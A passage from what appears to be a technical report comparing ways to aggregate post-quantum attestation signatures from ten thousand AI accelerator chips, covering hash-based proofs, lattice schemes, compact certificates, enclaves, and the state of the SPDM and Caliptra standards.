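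2. The program checks that every chip outside the list has a valid signature under its registered key, and that no chip counts twice.
3. The aggregator writes every step of the calculation into a large table and encodes it so that one false step would affect a large share of the entries.
4. It puts the entries into a hash tree. A hash of the root determines which entries it has to reveal, so it can't choose them itself.
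5. The verifier checks the revealed entries against the root and the program's rules.

Drake, Khovratovich and colleagues (2025) developed signatures for this purpose in *Hash-Based Multi-Signatures for Post-Quantum Ethereum*. Their later version, leanSig, is a variant of XMSS that uses the hash function Poseidon2 because proofs about it are fast (Project Eleven, *PQ Crypto Registry*). In a test with 1,550 signatures on an Apple M4 Max processor, leanEthereum's proving program, *leanVM*, handled 1,319 signatures per second with a 338-kibibyte proof, or 961 per second with a 228-kibibyte proof. At those speeds, signatures from ten thousand chips would take eight to ten seconds. Proofs of 126 to 176 kibibytes are possible if a mathematical conjecture holds.

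The proof's size barely grows with the cluster, because the program can also check earlier proofs and merge them into one. *Post Quantum Signature Aggregation* notes that such proofs grow very slowly with the size of the calculation. Merging takes time, though. When an Ethereum test network introduced it, one team's aggregator missed deadlines until the programmers made aggregation about three times as fast, according to LambdaClass' *ethlambda*.

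In November 2026, Ethereum's researchers recommended replacing Poseidon2 with the older Keccak-256, which cryptographers have studied much more. leanVM can still prove over 500,000 Keccak operations per second on their target hardware, according to *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (Danga, 2026). Checking an XMSS signature takes about 500 chain steps on average. If each step takes one Keccak operation, ten thousand signatures would again take about ten seconds to prove. Keccak also suits chip makers because ML-DSA uses the same function, so a chip with ML-DSA hardware already needs a fast version of it.

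One large advantage of a succinct proof over BLS is that the chips don't have to sign the same message, because the program can read each report and compare its measurements with the approved ones. The chips could therefore keep their random values and serial numbers in the reports. Hashing a report of about 4,200 bytes takes 31 Keccak operations, so hashing ten thousand reports adds only about 0.6 seconds of proving time. The chips could also sign with standard ML-DSA if the program included ML-DSA's arithmetic, which would take more proving time.

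The proof can name every exception and cover the six deviating chips' reports. The verifier has to trust the program and the proof software, but not the aggregator. An error in either the program or the proof software might let an operator attest a whole cluster of switched-off chips. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's leanVM Seeks to Bundle Post-Quantum Validator Signatures* (2026) reports that leanVM isn't ready for production and that its formal verification is still under way. Ethereum's developers also worry that only people with powerful machines will make proofs. That matters little in a cluster, where one aggregator is enough and the operator has plenty of computing power.

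### Lattice signatures that combine

No known post-quantum scheme can combine signatures into a result that stays the same size for any number of signers, as BLS does. The Ethereum page *snark aggregation* says more broadly that none can combine signatures the way BLS does, but Chipmunk, a 2023 scheme by Fleischhacker, Herold and colleagues, comes closer than that suggests.

Like XMSS, Chipmunk gives each chip a tree of one-time keys, with one key per round, but it replaces the hash chains with lattice algebra. A one-time key consists of two short secrets, s_0 and s_1, and the public values v_0 = As_0 and v_1 = As_1. The signature on a message with the hash h is

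σ = s_0 h + s_1

and the verifier checks that σ is short and that Aσ = v_0 h + v_1. The signature contains no random commitment, so every chip that signs m_0 uses the same h. The signatures can then be added, as can the connections between the one-time keys and the roots of the chips' trees, because Chipmunk's tree uses a lattice hash that preserves sums.

The aggregator multiplies each signature by a small weight derived from a hash, which blocks rogue keys. The sum of the weighted signatures still grows longer as chips join, so the designers have to fix a maximum number of signers and choose parameters large enough to support it. In Squirrel, Chipmunk's predecessor, one signature was 52 kilobytes and an aggregate of 4,096 signatures was 771 kilobytes. Chipmunk reduced the aggregate by a factor of 5.6, to about 140 kilobytes. An aggregate for ten thousand chips would be somewhat larger.

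With Chipmunk, the verifier needs no trusted party and gets a list of signers, so it can identify the exceptions. The six deviating chips would need a second aggregate. As with hashed coefficients, the verifier can't subtract missing chips from a stored total. As with XMSS, signing two messages in one round can expose the secrets.

Falcon, another lattice scheme that NIST has selected, has much shorter signatures than ML-DSA, at 666 bytes for the smaller version. Ten thousand take 6.7 megabytes. A Falcon signature is a pair of short polynomials that satisfy

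s_1 + s_2 h = H(salt, m)

Here h is the chip's public key and the salt is a random 40-byte value. This is a linear equation with a limit on length, and LaBRADOR, a lattice-based proof system from 2023, handles such statements efficiently. Aardal, Aranha and colleagues showed in *Aggregating Falcon Signatures with LaBRADOR* (2024) how to combine Falcon with LaBRADOR and proved the method secure.

In a test posted on Ethereum's research forum, the proof for ten thousand Falcon signatures was about 74 kilobytes. The aggregator took six seconds to make it. Verification took almost three seconds because the verifier still has to process every key. The verifier also needs the salts, which add 400 kilobytes unless each chip derives its salt from the round. Falcon's signing procedure normally uses floating-point arithmetic, which is awkward to build securely into a small attestation processor.

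All these lattice schemes depend on related assumptions. In late November 2026, Anthropic published theoretical results on lattices that it said "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The results don't threaten systems in use, and Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated. Still, the results are a reason to prefer hash-based signatures for chips that will stay in service for a decade or more.

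### Proving a quorum by sampling

Compact certificates avoid complicated proofs by showing the verifier only a sample of the signatures. Micali, Reyzin and colleagues introduced them in *Compact Certificates of Collective Knowledge* (2021) for blockchains, where a large majority is enough. The method works with ML-DSA or any other signature scheme:

1. The aggregator collects the signatures and puts them into a hash tree.
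2. It hashes the root, together with the message and the claimed number of signers, to pick random positions in the tree.
3. It sends the signatures at those positions and the hashes that connect them to the root.
4. The verifier recomputes the positions and checks the signatures.

Suppose the operator claims 9,990 signatures but has only t. Each pick finds a genuine signature with probability t/9,990, so all s picks find one with probability (t/9,990)^s. The operator can rearrange the tree and try again as often as its computers allow, so this probability has to be about 2^−128.

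| What the certificate proves | Picks needed | Size with ML-DSA-87 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5,000 chips signed | 129 | 0.7 MB |
| At least 6,667 signed | 220 | 1.2 MB |
| At least 9,000 signed | about 850 | 4.5 MB |
| At least 9,900 signed | about 9,800 | 33 MB, after removing repeats |

The sizes assume that the verifier already has the public keys. Sampling works well for proving that a two-thirds majority signed, but proving that 99% of chips signed requires most of the signatures. Sampling also can't show that exactly ten chips failed. The operator can list the ten, but the certificate doesn't prove that all the others signed.

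A verifier that picks the positions itself, after receiving the root, needs far fewer of them, because the operator gets only one attempt per round and so a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping detection may be acceptable. Proving that at least 9,900 chips signed would take about 760 picks and four megabytes. But other governments would have to believe that the verifier hadn't told the operator its choices in advance.

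### Letting one protected machine check everything

An enclave is a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. It could replace the cryptographic aggregate with one signed verdict:

1. The verifier and the operator agree on a checking program and publish its hash.
2. The enclave starts the program and creates a signing key. Its own attestation report connects this key with the program's hash.
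3. The program receives the verifier's nonce, collects all the chips' reports, checks them, and sorts the chips into healthy, deviating, silent and invalid.
4. It signs the nonce, the list of exceptions and a hash of everything it received.

A verdict signed with ML-DSA-87 takes about five kilobytes, plus the enclave's own report. The chips need no new signature scheme or default message. The enclave's program determines whether it names exceptions. NVIDIA's attestation service also signs a verdict after checking each report, but an enclave lets the verifier confirm which program did the checking.

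The drawback is that the verifier has to trust one machine instead of ten thousand separate signatures. If the operator runs the enclave in its own building, it could fake attestations for the whole cluster by extracting a single key. The 2025 TEE.fail attack recovered an attestation key by reading the traffic between an Intel processor and its memory with a probe that cost less than $1,000. Intel's enclaves have also used ECDSA on P-256 to sign their reports, so such an enclave wouldn't be post-quantum secure even if the program signed its verdict with ML-DSA.

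A verifier could reduce the risk by placing the checking machine in a sealed room, or by using a simple device that both sides have inspected. If the program arranges the reports in a hash tree, the verifier could also check a random sample of the original reports against the signed hash.

| Method | Data per round for 10,000 chips | Time to combine | What the verifier must trust besides the chips | Proves which chips failed to sign m_0 |
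|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ML-DSA-87 signatures | 46 MB | None | Nothing further | Yes |
| Hash-based signatures with a succinct proof | 230 to 350 KB | 8 to 10 s | The proof software | Yes |
| Chipmunk | Somewhat over 140 KB | Not comparable | Nothing further | Yes |
| Falcon with LaBRADOR | 74 KB, plus up to 400 KB of salts | 6 s | The proof software | Yes |
| Compact certificate for two thirds | 1.2 MB | Little beyond hashing | Nothing further | No |
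| Enclave | About 5 KB, plus its own report | A few seconds | The enclave, its maker and the checking program | Yes, if the enclave is honest |

### What chip makers and SPDM offer

The attestation standards cover only one of these methods, separate signatures. SPDM 1.4 supports ML-DSA and SLH-DSA but not Falcon, XMSS or Chipmunk, and it has no format for a proof that covers many chips. An aggregator could still compress ML-DSA signatures afterwards with a succinct proof, without changing SPDM.

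AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the Caliptra project, so its second generation, which includes hardware for ML-DSA-87, is the clearest public sign of what accelerator makers plan. The design makes post-quantum attestation possible in future accelerators but doesn't commit any of the companies to a date. Google was also among the eight companies that endorsed the government's December call for faster migration.

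Larger post-quantum signatures will require changes to existing programming interfaces. Replacing the 96-byte signature in an H100-style report with ML-DSA-87 would increase the report to between 8.2 and 9.2 kilobytes, overflowing the 8,192-byte buffer in NVIDIA's current interface. A chain of five ML-DSA-87 certificates would take at least 36 kilobytes, about seven times the space the interface reserves for it.

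Every certificate in that chain has to change, along with the chip's own key. If the maker's root certificate still uses a breakable curve, an operator that can break it can certify any ML-DSA keys it likes. The verifier also has to refuse ECDSA reports once the migration is complete, because otherwise the operator of a chip that supports both schemes could choose the weaker one.

Chips already in use could get an ML-DSA key in firmware, just as they could get a BLS key, but only while the ECDSA P-384 key that certifies the new key is still secure. Once the new key is in a public log, a later break of P-384 can't change that entry, though it could help an operator certify false keys for chips that hadn't yet registered.

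According to Matishak and Martin, an order from June 2026 requires US agencies to move digital signatures on their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2031, and on the rest by 2035. Accelerators bought in 2027 may still be running in 2031. The NSA warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to "costly hardware replacement", and Hurst advises buyers to ask how a device can change the algorithm that checks its firmware. If the change requires replacing the board, an inspector faces that problem across ten thousand chips.
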